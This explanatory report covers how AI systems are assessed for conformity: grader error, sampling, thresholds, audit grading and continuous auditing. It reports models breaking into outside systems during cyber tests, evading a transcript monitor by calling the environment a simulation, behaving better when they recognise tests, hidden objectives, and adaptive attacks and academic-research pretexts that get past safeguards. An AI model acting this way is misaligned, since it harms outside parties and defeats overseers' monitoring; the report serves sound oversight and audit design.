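All these calculations assume that the grader is always right. If a grader misses a tenth of bad answers, a service with a true failure rate of 11.1% appears to fail only 10% of the time (0.9 × 11.1% ≈ 10%). It would then just pass China's 90% test when it should have failed.

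Graders also sometimes reject good answers. If *f* is the true failure rate, *d* the share of bad answers that the grader catches and *a* the share of good answers that it wrongly rejects, then:

observed failure rate = *d* × *f* + *a* × (1 − *f*)

With *d* at 90% and *a* at 2%, an observed rate of 10% means a true rate of about 9.1%. The two kinds of mistake partly cancel out, so an assessor who knows the rate of only one can correct the result in the wrong direction.

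When failures are rare, most of the answers a grader rejects are good. If 1 in 10,000 answers is bad and the grader rejects 1% of good ones, about 99 of every 100 rejections are mistakes. People can recheck the rejected answers with fairly little effort. Finding bad answers that the grader accepted is much harder, because they are mixed in with thousands of good ones. If the grader catches only 90% of failures, supporting a claimed failure rate below 1 in 10,000 also takes about 33,000 trials with no detected failures, instead of 30,000.

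Appendix B of GB/T 45654 has both people and software grade the outputs, and both results have to reach 90%. Using both is better than relying on either alone, but the appendix sets no minimum accuracy for the graders. The keyword list has to cover only 17 of the 31 risks, so a software check that relied on keywords could miss the other 14. The appendix also expects providers to use classification models both to filter training data and to grade outputs. If the same classifier does both jobs, harmful content it doesn't recognise can get into the training data, appear in the outputs and pass the grading.

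An assessor can estimate how often the grader is wrong by having two people regrade a random sample of answers, including some that the grader accepted. In the example with the 11.1% failure rate, the grader accepts 900 of 1,000 answers, and about 11 of those are bad. Rechecking 300 of the accepted answers would find about four of the bad ones. If the two people often disagree, the definition of failure probably needs rewriting before anyone tests the model again.

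### TÜV AUSTRIA's method

TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company, has been developing an audit catalogue for machine learning since 2019 with researchers at Johannes Kepler University Linz. The catalogue covers software security, ethics and data privacy as well as how well the model works. Schweighofer and colleagues set out three conditions for a valid verdict on performance:

1. The developer defines the application domain statistically.
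2. The developer derives minimum performance requirements from the system's purpose, the law and a risk analysis.
3. A statistical test on fresh, independent samples from the domain shows that the system meets them.

The domain definition describes how the inputs arise, the technical conditions they have to meet, and how to sample them. The sampling method can change what a score means. Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a system that detects scratches on metal parts, of which 80% are blue and 20% are red. In a simple random sample, the system could score 80% by getting every blue part right and every red part wrong. If the sample has equal numbers of each colour, a system that scores 80% must get at least 60% of the red parts right.

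An assessor of the ambulance model has the same choice when testing accents. A random sample of calls shows how often the model fails overall, while a sample with equal numbers of calls for each accent shows whether it fails more often for one group. The criterion should require both samples if the harm is serious.

TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors have repeatedly found the same kinds of mistake:

- Developers tested a system on data from the German-speaking countries, although they meant to sell it across Europe.
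- They imitated difficult operating conditions with image filters, so neither the training nor the test included the real conditions.
- They put images from one video into both the training data and the test data.
- They chose a test set too small to support any firm conclusion, or did no statistical test.
- They saw a pattern in the model's failures and ignored it because the overall score looked good.

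The shared video is an example of data leakage, where the model gets information in training that makes the test too easy. A well-known system for detecting pneumonia had the same fault. Its developers randomly split 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, so some patients had images in both the training and test sets. The model could do well partly by recognising the patient. In later versions the developers kept each patient's images in the same set, and performance fell.

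To prevent leakage, Schweighofer and colleagues want even the development team to be unable to inspect the test data. This is much stricter than the Chinese standard GB/T 45654, under which providers write their own question banks. GB/T 45654 also suggests building a bank of risky questions, using it to improve the model and testing the model on it again. It treats this bank as separate from the one for the final assessment, but does not prohibit providers from putting the same questions in both.

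The method is easier to apply to metal parts than to a general chatbot. A factory can list the parts it makes, but nobody can list everything people will ask a chatbot, and the questions change once people learn what it can do. Schweighofer and colleagues accept that readers will interpret a written description of a domain slightly differently, and propose the understanding of an "average informed user" as the standard. Readers applying that standard may agree on whether a photograph is too dark, but they are less likely to agree on which chatbot conversations are typical.

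Narrow products avoid much of this problem. The parcel company can draw its test from real customer messages, as long as it keeps some that the developers have never seen. Before launch it has no messages to the chatbot, so it could use old emails for a first test and repeat the test after a short trial with staff checking every rating.

### Who should set the threshold

China sets one threshold for every service. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard for the AI Act also known as prEN 18228, instead requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk and specifies no acceptable level. The draft went out for comment in May 2026, and publication is due in March 2027.

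There are good reasons to let providers set the level. As Bisconti and Galisai point out, the right number depends on the use, and the provider knows more than a committee does about how people will use the product. The draft also covers risks to fundamental rights, where a percentage in a European standard can be hard to defend because it would imply that some unlawful discrimination is acceptable. A number in a standard may also stay unchanged for years while models improve, until every product meets a threshold that was once demanding.

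Providers that set their own acceptance levels have a reason to make them lenient, because they also bear the consequences of failing. Requiring an "objective" criterion doesn't prevent this, since the word means only that someone can check the criterion. "The model shall miss no more than one emergency call in five" is objective, but no ambulance service should accept it. Two providers of the same kind of product could also choose different levels and both claim to conform, leaving buyers to discover the difference. The draft defines acceptable risk as the level accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society", which a provider's managers are poorly placed to represent.

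A fixed threshold can treat failures of different severity alike. GB/T 45654 counts an answer that promotes terrorism and one that breaches business ethics as one failure each, and applies the same overall 10% limit to both. But every provider knows the limit before it starts, a small company doesn't need a statistician to choose it, and outsiders can challenge it, which they can't do when a company keeps its threshold private.

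The best arrangement is to split the decision, much as Bisconti and Galisai propose. A general standard can fix the method, including the 95% confidence level, a minimum number of independent trials and a requirement to report every attempt. Sector regulators can set the highest acceptable failure rate where people could die. Providers can set the other limits, as long as they do so before testing, publish them and give reasons that an assessor can reject.

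A provider with no obvious threshold could start from the performance of the people or system the AI replaces. If call handlers miss 1 in 200 urgent calls, the ambulance service has a strong argument against accepting a model that misses more. But the service would need to measure the call handlers' miss rate first, and matching that rate shouldn't be enough if it is poor.

### When test results stop predicting behaviour

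A good sample predicts behaviour only if the model and its inputs stay roughly the same after the test. With AI systems, this condition can fail in several ways.

Test questions can leak into the training data. If a model gives clean answers to 85% of new questions, but has already seen 40% of the test and gives clean answers to all of those, it will score 91% and pass a test that requires 90%. Keeping the questions secret helps only until they are first used, since a provider that runs the model for the assessor can record every question. For important tests, the assessor should write new questions each time and compare the model's scores on the new and old questions. A much lower score on the new questions suggests that the model had learned the old ones.

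Attackers don't choose requests at random, and they learn from each refusal. Even without those advantages, if a model fails on 1 in 1,000 randomly chosen harmful requests, someone who makes 3,000 different attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. Bit Wise points out that the Chinese question-and-answer tests don't require anyone to try to trick the model, so a model that refuses a direct question could pass even if it answers when the user claims to be doing academic research.

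In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attacked 12 published defences for language models, most of which were originally reported to stop nearly all attacks. By adapting their attacks to each defence, the researchers got past most of them more than 90% of the time. A criterion for deliberate misuse should therefore specify the attackers' skill, time and access instead of a failure rate on a fixed list of attacks. For example, it could state, "Three experienced testers, each with 40 hours and full knowledge of the safeguards, shall not obtain any of the listed outputs." A pass would not give the probability of failure, but it would show how much effort the safeguards withstood.

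A test result applies to one version of a model, with one system prompt and one set of filters. GB/T 45654 requires a new assessment after "important" updates but doesn't define the word, so a provider can decide that a change wasn't important. A better criterion would list the changes that always require a new test, including a new model, a new system prompt and the removal of a filter. A company that uses a model through its supplier's interface also needs a contract that requires the supplier to announce changes, or it may not know that a new test is due.

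Frequent updates also bring back the problem of repeated attempts. If a developer tests 20 versions, each with a true rate of exactly 90%, against the stricter pass mark of 916, the chance that at least one passes is nearly two in three. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a correction that divides the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of tests. This makes each test harder to pass, so the developer would do better to choose a version using other data and run the final test once.

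Navaie raises the hardest case, a model that behaves better because it recognises the test. In 2025, researchers including staff of the safety organisation Apollo Research found that leading models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use far better than chance. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily change its behaviour, but an assessor has to allow for the possibility.

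An assessor can reduce the risk by drawing test inputs from real use and by grading a random sample of live answers after launch. If the parcel chatbot misses 2 of 1,000 urgent messages in the test and 20 of 1,000 in service, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The chatbot may have recognised the test, an unannounced update may have changed it, or customers may be writing different messages, and the company would have to investigate. Whatever the cause, the operator should treat the live figure as the failure rate until it has a better one.

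## Judging conformity as an independent assessor

A chatbot that misses 20 of 1,000 urgent messages in service fails a criterion that allows less than 1%. Customers want to know whether the company conforms to the standard as a whole, so assessors need a procedure for using dozens of such results to decide. The best-known rules are in ISO/IEC 17021-1, the international standard for bodies that audit and certify management systems. The Philippine accreditation body, which assesses these bodies, turned the rules into a list of questions in *Assessment Checklist for ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 + ISO/IEC 17021-3:2017* (2021).

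### The assessor's procedure

1. Fix the scope and the version. The scope covers the system, sites and dates under assessment, and the version is the edition of the standard. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the certification body settles the scope after discussing it with the client. A client can use that discussion to leave out its riskiest product, so the assessor should also record what the scope omits.
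2. Decide which requirements apply. A company gains from calling a requirement inapplicable, so the assessor should ask for a reason and check it against the system. A chatbot company might say that it uses no public training data, for example, when it has fine-tuned its model on posts from a public forum.
3. Choose the sample. The assessor picks the records, people and sites, as well as the model outputs. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the audit programme to take account of shift work, which gives an assessor a good chance of discovering that nobody reviews the chatbot's ratings at night.
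4. Gather evidence through interviews, observation, documents and tests. What an employee says in an interview becomes audit evidence only once the assessor has verified it.
5. Reach a verdict on each requirement, with NIST's "determine if" statements or similar criteria.
6. Grade each nonconformity.
7. Combine the verdicts under a rule that the company knew in advance.
8. Report. The report gives the scope, the criteria, the findings with their evidence and any disagreement that remains, and warns that the audit relied on a sample. Someone who took no part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate.

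For each nonconformity, the auditor must cite a specific requirement and the evidence that it was not met. An acceptable finding would be "Provision 5.2.2-5: the operator's records for 2026 contain no test of the recovery plan". "Recovery planning is weak" would be rejected because it cites neither a requirement nor evidence. The auditor must not suggest the cause or the solution, because an auditor who designed the fix would be judging their own work at the next audit.

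### When the assessor can't tell

Four verdicts cover nearly every case.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Met | The evidence satisfies the criterion | The override control works in every test |
| Not met | The evidence shows a failure | The operator has never tested its recovery plan |
| Not applicable | The requirement's condition doesn't hold | The developer used no public training data |
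| Not determinable | The evidence doesn't settle the matter | The operator deleted the logs that would show how often reviewers caught mistakes |

Many schemes omit the last verdict. NIST's "other than satisfied", for instance, covers both a control that failed and one the assessor couldn't get enough information about, so a reader of the report can't tell which happened.

However, a company shouldn't benefit from withholding evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors already do. This is fair if the company has the evidence or should have kept it. If nobody knows how to produce the evidence, the assessor should leave the verdict as "not determinable" and withhold any claim that depends on it.

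### Major and minor nonconformities

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, as given in European Accreditation's *Definition of nonconformity*, a nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results and minor if it doesn't. Several minor nonconformities on the same requirement can amount to a major one if they point to a systemic failure. Schellman, a US audit firm, describes a minor nonconformity as a lapse in a procedure that exists. An operator with no means of logging overrides would therefore probably receive a major nonconformity.

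The grade matters because of what the company has to do before it can have a certificate.

| Stage | Major | Minor |
|---|---|---|
| First certificate | The certification body verifies that the company has fixed the problem | The body accepts the company's plan for fixing it |
| Delay | If the body can't verify the fix within six months of the main audit, it repeats that audit | The body usually checks the fix at the next yearly audit |
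| Yearly audit | People outside the audit team review whether the certificate can continue | The team leader's positive conclusion is enough |
| Renewal, normally every three years | The body verifies the fix before the certificate expires, or doesn't renew it | The body accepts the plan |

A certification body can suspend a certificate if the company persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, or refuses an audit. The suspension usually lasts no more than six months. The body then restores the certificate, withdraws it or removes the failing part of the business from the certificate's scope. According to its *Procedure for suspension and withdrawal of certificate*, DNV also withdraws a certificate when suspension would be inadequate.

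A company can therefore hold a valid certificate while it fails a requirement. The Dutch accreditation body, RvA, objected to such a case in 2018. A company seeking a quality management certificate had left two required subjects out of its management review. Its certification body graded this as minor and issued the certificate after the company added the subjects to its template, but before the company had held a review with the new template. RvA wanted every failure to meet a requirement of the standard to count as major. European Accreditation published a reply saying that the standard allows conditional closure of minor findings and that the grade depends on the context.

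RvA's concern was valid, but its solution would delay certificates over trivial omissions. A bigger problem for AI is that the grade depends on "intended results", which, according to the reply, can vary with what each organisation wants from the standard. If the chatbot company's objectives cover speed and cost but not customers' safety, it can argue that poor human oversight doesn't affect its intended results. An AI standard should itself set a minimum list of results, or list failures that are always major.

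Assessors can also be tempted to avoid the word "nonconformity". A certification body described by European Accreditation (2020) had two further grades, "observation" and "opportunity for improvement", and neither required the client to do anything before the decision. ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids auditors from recording a nonconformity as an opportunity for improvement. *Guidelines on Grading of Nonconformities* (2022), from the Philippine accreditation body PAB, has a useful rule that its own assessors grade only on findings recorded during the assessment, so an important client's reputation should not affect the grade.

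### Extra rules for certifying AI management systems

ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to management systems of every kind, from quality to the environment. ISO (2025) published an additional standard, ISO/IEC 42006, for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. It includes a binding annex on how much time an audit needs. The Indian accreditation body reproduces many of its other rules in NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026):

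- A certification body may not sell its certification clients consulting on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. It may teach public courses, as long as it gives only generic, publicly available information.
- It may not carry out a client's internal audits, even if it calls them inspections or assessments.
- Every auditor needs to be able to apply knowledge of AI, but the team can share out the technical knowledge of the client's particular field.
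- The team as a whole has to be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed.
- The people who review the audit, take the decision and handle appeals need the relevant knowledge too.
- The body needs insurance or an equivalent, with cover in proportion to its clients' turnover.

The rule on tracing harm is the most valuable for safety, because it requires auditors to start from an incident and examine the process behind it. But the certificate concerns the management system, so an audit team could follow every rule in ISO/IEC 42006 without measuring how often the client's chatbot is wrong.

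Accredited certification is recent. According to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025), a company announcement from November 2025, the British body BSI was the first that the UK's accreditation service approved for ISO/IEC 42001. (The German cyber security agency has the same initials.)

### Three rules for combining verdicts

Suppose two companies seek certification against the 49 "shall" provisions of EN 304 223, four of which don't apply to either company. Company A meets 42 of the remaining 45. It forgot to log one override, left one model out of its inventory and reviewed its training a month late, and the assessor grades all three failures as minor. Company B meets 44, but it has never tested its recovery plan and its fallback doesn't work, which the assessor grades as a major failure.

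| Rule | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Every requirement must pass | Fails | Fails |
| The score must be at least 80% | Passes with 93% | Passes with 98% |
| No major nonconformity | Passes, with a plan for the three minors | Fails |

The score puts the companies in the wrong order. Even if the recovery plan were weighted five times as heavily as any other requirement, company B would still score 90%. The drafter could raise the pass mark to 91%, but a rule that recovery plans must work would be simpler and harder to get around.

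Requiring every provision to pass makes the certificate's meaning clearest, but it magnifies the effect of an assessor's small mistakes. Suppose an assessor wrongly fails 2% of the requirements that a company meets, and the mistakes are independent. A company that meets all 45 requirements then has only a 40% chance of passing (0.98⁴⁵), and two such assessors would disagree about whether to certify it almost half the time. The rule works better for a short list of requirements with clear tests.

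Under the "no major" rule, a company can pass with minor lapses but can't offset a dangerous failure by doing well elsewhere, so the rule is the best choice for most AI standards. Its weakness is that a single grading decision can determine the result. A standard that uses it should name the requirements for which any failure is major, and a certificate should disclose how many minor findings remain open.

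Under any of these rules, the assessor should exclude requirements judged "not applicable" from the count and withhold the certificate if any essential requirement is judged "not determinable".

### Whether assessors agree with one another

There seems to be no published study in which two certification bodies independently audited the same AI system against the same standard. The nearest evidence comes from related work on AI and from inspections in other fields.

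For Stanford's 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, two researchers independently scored ten AI developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the developer disclosed the sources of its training data. They agreed on 85.2% of the 1,000 scores, though some of that agreement would have happened by chance. The developers' average published score was 37 out of 100, and two people who each said yes at random 37% of the time would agree on about 53% of scores. The researchers therefore achieved roughly two-thirds of the possible agreement beyond chance, which is respectable. But they belonged to the team that wrote the indicators, and they used only public information. Outside assessors who had to interpret a phrase like "proportionate protections" would probably agree less often.

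Two reviews of compliance with New York City's law on hiring algorithms, which requires an independent bias audit, differed much more. The city's enforcement agency reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of noncompliance. The state comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and reported in December 2025 finding at least 17 potential cases. The reviews differed in method and thoroughness, so comparing them isn't a reliable measure of how often assessors agree.

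The best experiment comes from restaurant inspections. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, worked with the health department for Seattle and King County, which randomly assigned half its food safety inspectors to a peer review programme. Pairs of inspectors visited the same restaurant, recorded violations separately and compared notes. They disagreed 60% of the time, although they saw the same conditions and used the same code. The department used the disagreements to find unclear rules and write guidance. Across more than 28,000 ordinary inspections, inspectors in the programme went on to record 17% to 19% more violations than the others, and differences between inspectors appeared to shrink.

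AI certification bodies could copy this cheaply. Two assessors could separately judge whether each company meets the same tenth of its requirements, then publish how often they disagreed before discussing their judgments. The disagreement rate would help buyers decide how far to trust a certificate.

### AIUC-1 and the problem of who pays

AIUC-1 divides the assessor's work between two organisations. AIUC writes the standard, tests the AI agent and issues the certificate. An outside audit firm, such as Schellman, examines the policies and records of the company seeking certification and checks whether its controls operate.

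Critics see a conflict of interest in AIUC's role. It earns more if more companies get certified, and it controls the tests and the difficulty of the requirements. The audit firm offers some protection, but it can't correct a standard that is too easy or a technical test run by someone else. AIUC replies that it also insures agents and bears losses on those it certifies, so a lenient certificate would cost it money.

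This is a better answer than most certification bodies could give, since they get paid whether or not the product later fails. How good it is depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears itself, because insurers often pass much of their risk to others. It also works only for agents that AIUC insures and harms that lead to a claim. If a chatbot gives thousands of people slightly bad advice and none of them sues, the insurer loses nothing.

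There is strong evidence that payment affects auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. Under this usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the plants polluted less.

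AIUC could adopt parts of this without giving up its insurance business. It could assign audit firms to companies instead of letting companies choose, and have an outside laboratory repeat a random sample of its technical tests. ISO/IEC 17021-1 would also require someone other than the auditors to make the certification decision. That standard covers management systems, not AI agents, but the rule would suit both.

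### Assurance levels for frontier developers

Companies that build the most capable models are also hard to assess because their evidence is secret and they understand it better than anyone else. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Time and access | What the audit could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
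| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; testing through an interface and some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment, or a gap between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months; deeper access to systems, interviews and decision records | Problems outside the sample, or sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to all models and continuous monitoring | Compromised monitoring or collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
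| AAL-4 | Continuous; checks on the hardware and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

A high level doesn't mean that a company's safeguards are good. An AAL-3 audit could find them terrible, and a company with excellent safeguards might only have had an AAL-1 audit. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time.

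The proposal focuses on the whole company because an accurate audit of a model can still misjudge the risk. An auditor might find that the public chatbot is well protected and never see an internal version with fewer safeguards and more permissions. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to expire when those conditions change.

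Like NIST's depth and coverage, the levels describe how thoroughly the auditor looked. They don't define what counts as a pass, so a company could have a very thorough audit against weak requirements.

### Claims that behavioural tests can't support

The position paper *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, May 2026) examines 21 laws, guidelines and other governance documents. It argues that many of them call for evidence that current tests can't supply, such as evidence that a model has no hidden objectives. A model that hides an objective during testing can produce the same answers as a model without one.

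For example, suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If such a model would always behave well in the test, a clean result leaves the chance at 10%, however many questions the assessor asks. If the model would reveal the objective in one assessment out of ten, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 9%. Behavioural tests can still prove that a model has a dangerous ability, or measure how often it makes ordinary mistakes, and Seth and Sankarapu accept them for such purposes.

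Their answer is to give independent assessors access to the inside of the model, in a secure computing environment that keeps the developer's secrets. They want three kinds of evidence:

- A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, for instance to detect deception. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.
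- Activation patching changes part of the internal activity to see whether the behaviour changes with it. This helps to show that the part causes the behaviour.
- A comparison of the model before and after safety training shows whether the relevant internal pattern appeared during that training.

An independent body would set minimum scores in advance, and the assessor would publish the result even if it couldn't reproduce the developer's evidence. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and smaller-scale patching are feasible now on models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but the full programme on the largest models is not.

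Seth and Sankarapu are right about what behavioural tests can't show, but their proposed pilot wouldn't show it either. It covers only claims that an assessor can check on a set of test cases, such as "the model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons". "The model has no hidden objectives" can't be checked that way. A probe that recognises the kinds of deception in its training examples may also miss other kinds. Seth and Sankarapu worry that internal evidence could make weak claims look scientific, which is why they want three methods to agree. They add that if the pilot fails, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to prove.

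Drafters can follow that advice already. An assessor checking "The model shall have no hidden objectives" would have to answer "not determinable" for every model. A requirement that the developer give assessors specified internal access and publish their findings is less ambitious, but an assessor can tell whether the developer has met it.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two leading developers gave outside evaluators more access in late 2026. Anthropic announced in October that six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes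 independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These arrangements deal with several weaknesses of a short audit. An evaluator who spends months at the company can see how it makes decisions and notice when practice differs from policy. Goodfire and Transluce also specialise in studying the internals of models, so they could in principle supply some of the evidence that Seth and Sankarapu want.

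Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound more independent than it is, because a bank can't refuse examiners, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI invited their evaluators and set the terms. Even legal powers don't guarantee independence. A review that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned after the 2008 financial crisis found that its examiners had become too deferential to the banks they supervised. Rotating the evaluators every year or two would reduce this risk, though new evaluators would know the company less well.

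An embedded evaluator is also not necessarily a conformity assessor. Their report on interesting or worrying behaviour can be more useful than a certificate, but it doesn't lead to a pass or a fail without numbered requirements and acceptance criteria.

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any US state. But a developer that releases a model every few months could replace the audited model several times before the next audit.

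### Continuous assessment

ETSI's TS 104 008, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), automates most stages of an ordinary audit to keep up with such frequent changes.

| Stage | One-off audit | TS 104 008 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The auditor identifies them for each audit | The organisation compiles them before the first cycle |
| Planning | The auditor plans the visit | The provider turns each requirement into a metric, a threshold and a schedule |
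| Evidence | The auditor collects it during the visit | Software collects it from logs, data and models |
| Findings | The auditor judges the evidence | Software compares each result with its threshold |
| Report | One report at the end | A new conformity status after each cycle |
| Follow-up | The auditor checks the fixes later | The next cycle shows whether the fixes worked |

A cycle can start on a schedule, after an update, or after a problem such as a sudden drop in performance. The provider can use the results for a self-assessment or pass them to an independent assessor. A certification body can also connect its own software to the evidence and maintain a "living certificate", which it renews or revokes as the results change.

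In one of ETSI's invented examples, a demand-forecasting system has a limit of 0.20 on an index of how far live data have drifted from the training data. The index reaches 0.27 and stays above the limit for three days, a breach that a yearly audit could easily miss. The system's status changes to "non-conformant (temporary)", and the provider gets eight days to retrain the model and adjust how it processes data.

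ETSI's other example is a customer-support assistant that might leak personal data. The requirement prohibits any readable personal data in its answers or logs, but the threshold permits detected leaks in up to 0.5% of them. The assistant passes with a result of 0.3%. At that rate, about 30 of every 10,000 answers and log entries would contain detected personal data, and the report would still list the assistant as conforming to a requirement that allows none. ETSI explains that a limit of zero is often impractical because detection tools raise false alarms. In that case, people should check the alarms, or the requirement should state the actual limit.

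The provider's own engineers set that 0.5%. Under TS 104 008, the provider takes the lead in choosing metrics and thresholds and has to justify them, and an outside assessor verifies or formally accepts them "where applicable". The choice of thresholds matters more in an automated assessment than in an ordinary audit, because the software will apply a bad threshold every week. An independent assessor should therefore approve the thresholds before the first cycle, and visit occasionally to judge what the software can't measure, such as whether the reviewers have enough time to disagree with the chatbot.

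## A worked example from principle to verdict

This example starts with the principle "Testing an AI system must not harm anyone outside the test" and follows it through to a verdict and a revision. ETSI's examples of continuous assessment start later, with an existing requirement. The hazard is real, but the provisions, the company under assessment and its results are fictional.

### The hazard

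Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test asked Claude to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional target's network. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In one incident, Claude accessed several hundred rows of production data in a real company's database.

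Nobody noticed the incidents for months, and Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its own models had broken into another company's systems. By 24 July, a review of 141,006 runs had uncovered three of the incidents, the earliest from April, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The review missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. The connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the environments, and neither knew about it. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had depended mostly on one safeguard, which was setting up the environment correctly.

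It isn't clear that any law required more. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. But the AI Act exempts research, and legal experts question whether it covers incidents during testing. In the United States, the most detailed federal guidance on securing test environments is voluntary (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). For now, a contract or a certification scheme would be the surest way to require containment.

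### A poor first draft

A committee in a hurry might write, "Test environments should be appropriately isolated." This has at least six faults:

- "Should" makes it only a recommendation.
- "Appropriately" lets each company set its own standard. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran tests in which it had deliberately given AI agents internet access, and some of them targeted real people, as AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes. The environments did separate the agents from AISI's other systems, so AISI could have called them appropriately isolated.
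- It names no responsible party. A company that builds environments could assume that its client checks the connections, while the client assumes that the builder has closed them.
- It gives no time. An environment could be closed in January and open by April.
- It deals only with prevention. If the isolation fails, nobody has to notice, stop the test or tell the people affected.
- It has no acceptance criterion, so an assessor who finds an open connection can't tell whether one is too many.

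### Five provisions

Three failures must occur for an outsider to be harmed as in the Claude incidents: someone leaves a connection open, nobody finds it before the run, and nobody stops the run in time. The harm gets worse if nobody tells the victim. The committee can write one provision for each of these four failures and a fifth on the content of the model's prompt.

The provisions need two responsible parties. The *builder* sets up the environment, and the *tester* starts the runs. In the Claude tests, Irregular was the builder and Anthropic was the tester. If the builder has to close the connections and the tester has to check them, both must make a mistake before a run starts with an open internet connection. A company that does both jobs has both sets of duties.

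- **TST-001:** Where a test does not need the internet, the builder shall block every connection from the test environment to outside systems, except the connection to the model.
- **TST-002:** Where a test does not need the internet, the tester shall start each run only after an attempt to reach outside systems from the test environment has failed.
- **TST-003:** If a model contacts a system that is not on the tester's list for the test, then the tester shall stop the run within one minute.
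- **TST-004:** When the tester learns that a run has reached a system that is not on the tester's list for the test, the tester shall notify the system's owner within 72 hours.
- **TST-005:** The tester should instruct the model in each prompt to contact only the systems on the tester's list for the test.

| Code | Responsible party | Verb | Weight | Acceptance criterion | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
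| TST-001 | Builder | shall | Essential | The assessor picks at least 59 environments at random and can't reach an outside system from any of them | The assessor's own connection tests |
| TST-002 | Tester | shall | Essential | For the latest run in each of those environments, the log shows a failed attempt before the start | Time-stamped logs of attempts and runs |
| TST-003 | Tester | shall | Essential | The tester's monitoring stops all of 20 staged contacts within a minute; in ten of them, the model's written reasoning calls the environment a simulation | Recordings of the staged runs |
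| TST-004 | Tester | shall | Ordinary | For each such event in the past year, the tester tried at least two ways of contacting the owner within 72 hours | Incident records, messages and network logs |
| TST-005 | Tester | should | Advisory | The prompt contains the instruction, or the tester has recorded a reason for leaving it out | Prompts and recorded reasons |

Any failure of an "essential" requirement is a major nonconformity. The assessor grades a failure of an "ordinary" requirement by its effect. Not following an "advisory" provision requires only a recorded reason.

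The odd-looking condition in TST-003 comes from the real case. Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. One monitor, which reviews transcripts after a run, flagged only about 1% of the actions of Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident. The model's reasoning repeatedly described the environment as a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the actions as harmless. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. A tester could avoid the problem by watching network traffic, which doesn't depend on the model's account of its actions. Even so, 20 successful stops are a small sample, and a monitor that misses as many as 14% of contacts could still plausibly pass.

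The 72-hour deadline in TST-004 is a compromise between the victim's need to know quickly and the time the tester may need to work out who owns a system. Anthropic would have come close to the limit, as it identified three incidents on a Friday and notified the affected organisations the following Monday. It was still trying to reach one of them when it published its account three days later. Requiring two ways of contacting the owner allows for that difficulty. No deadline that starts when the tester learns of a break-in could have helped the victim of the January incident before August, so earlier help depends on TST-003.

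TST-004 also avoids an argument about what the model was supposed to do. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a voluntary guide from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a control incident partly by whether an AI agent took significant "uninstructed" actions. A company could reply that its model was following an instruction to break into a target and picked the wrong one. Under TST-004, it only matters whether the run reached a system that wasn't on the list.

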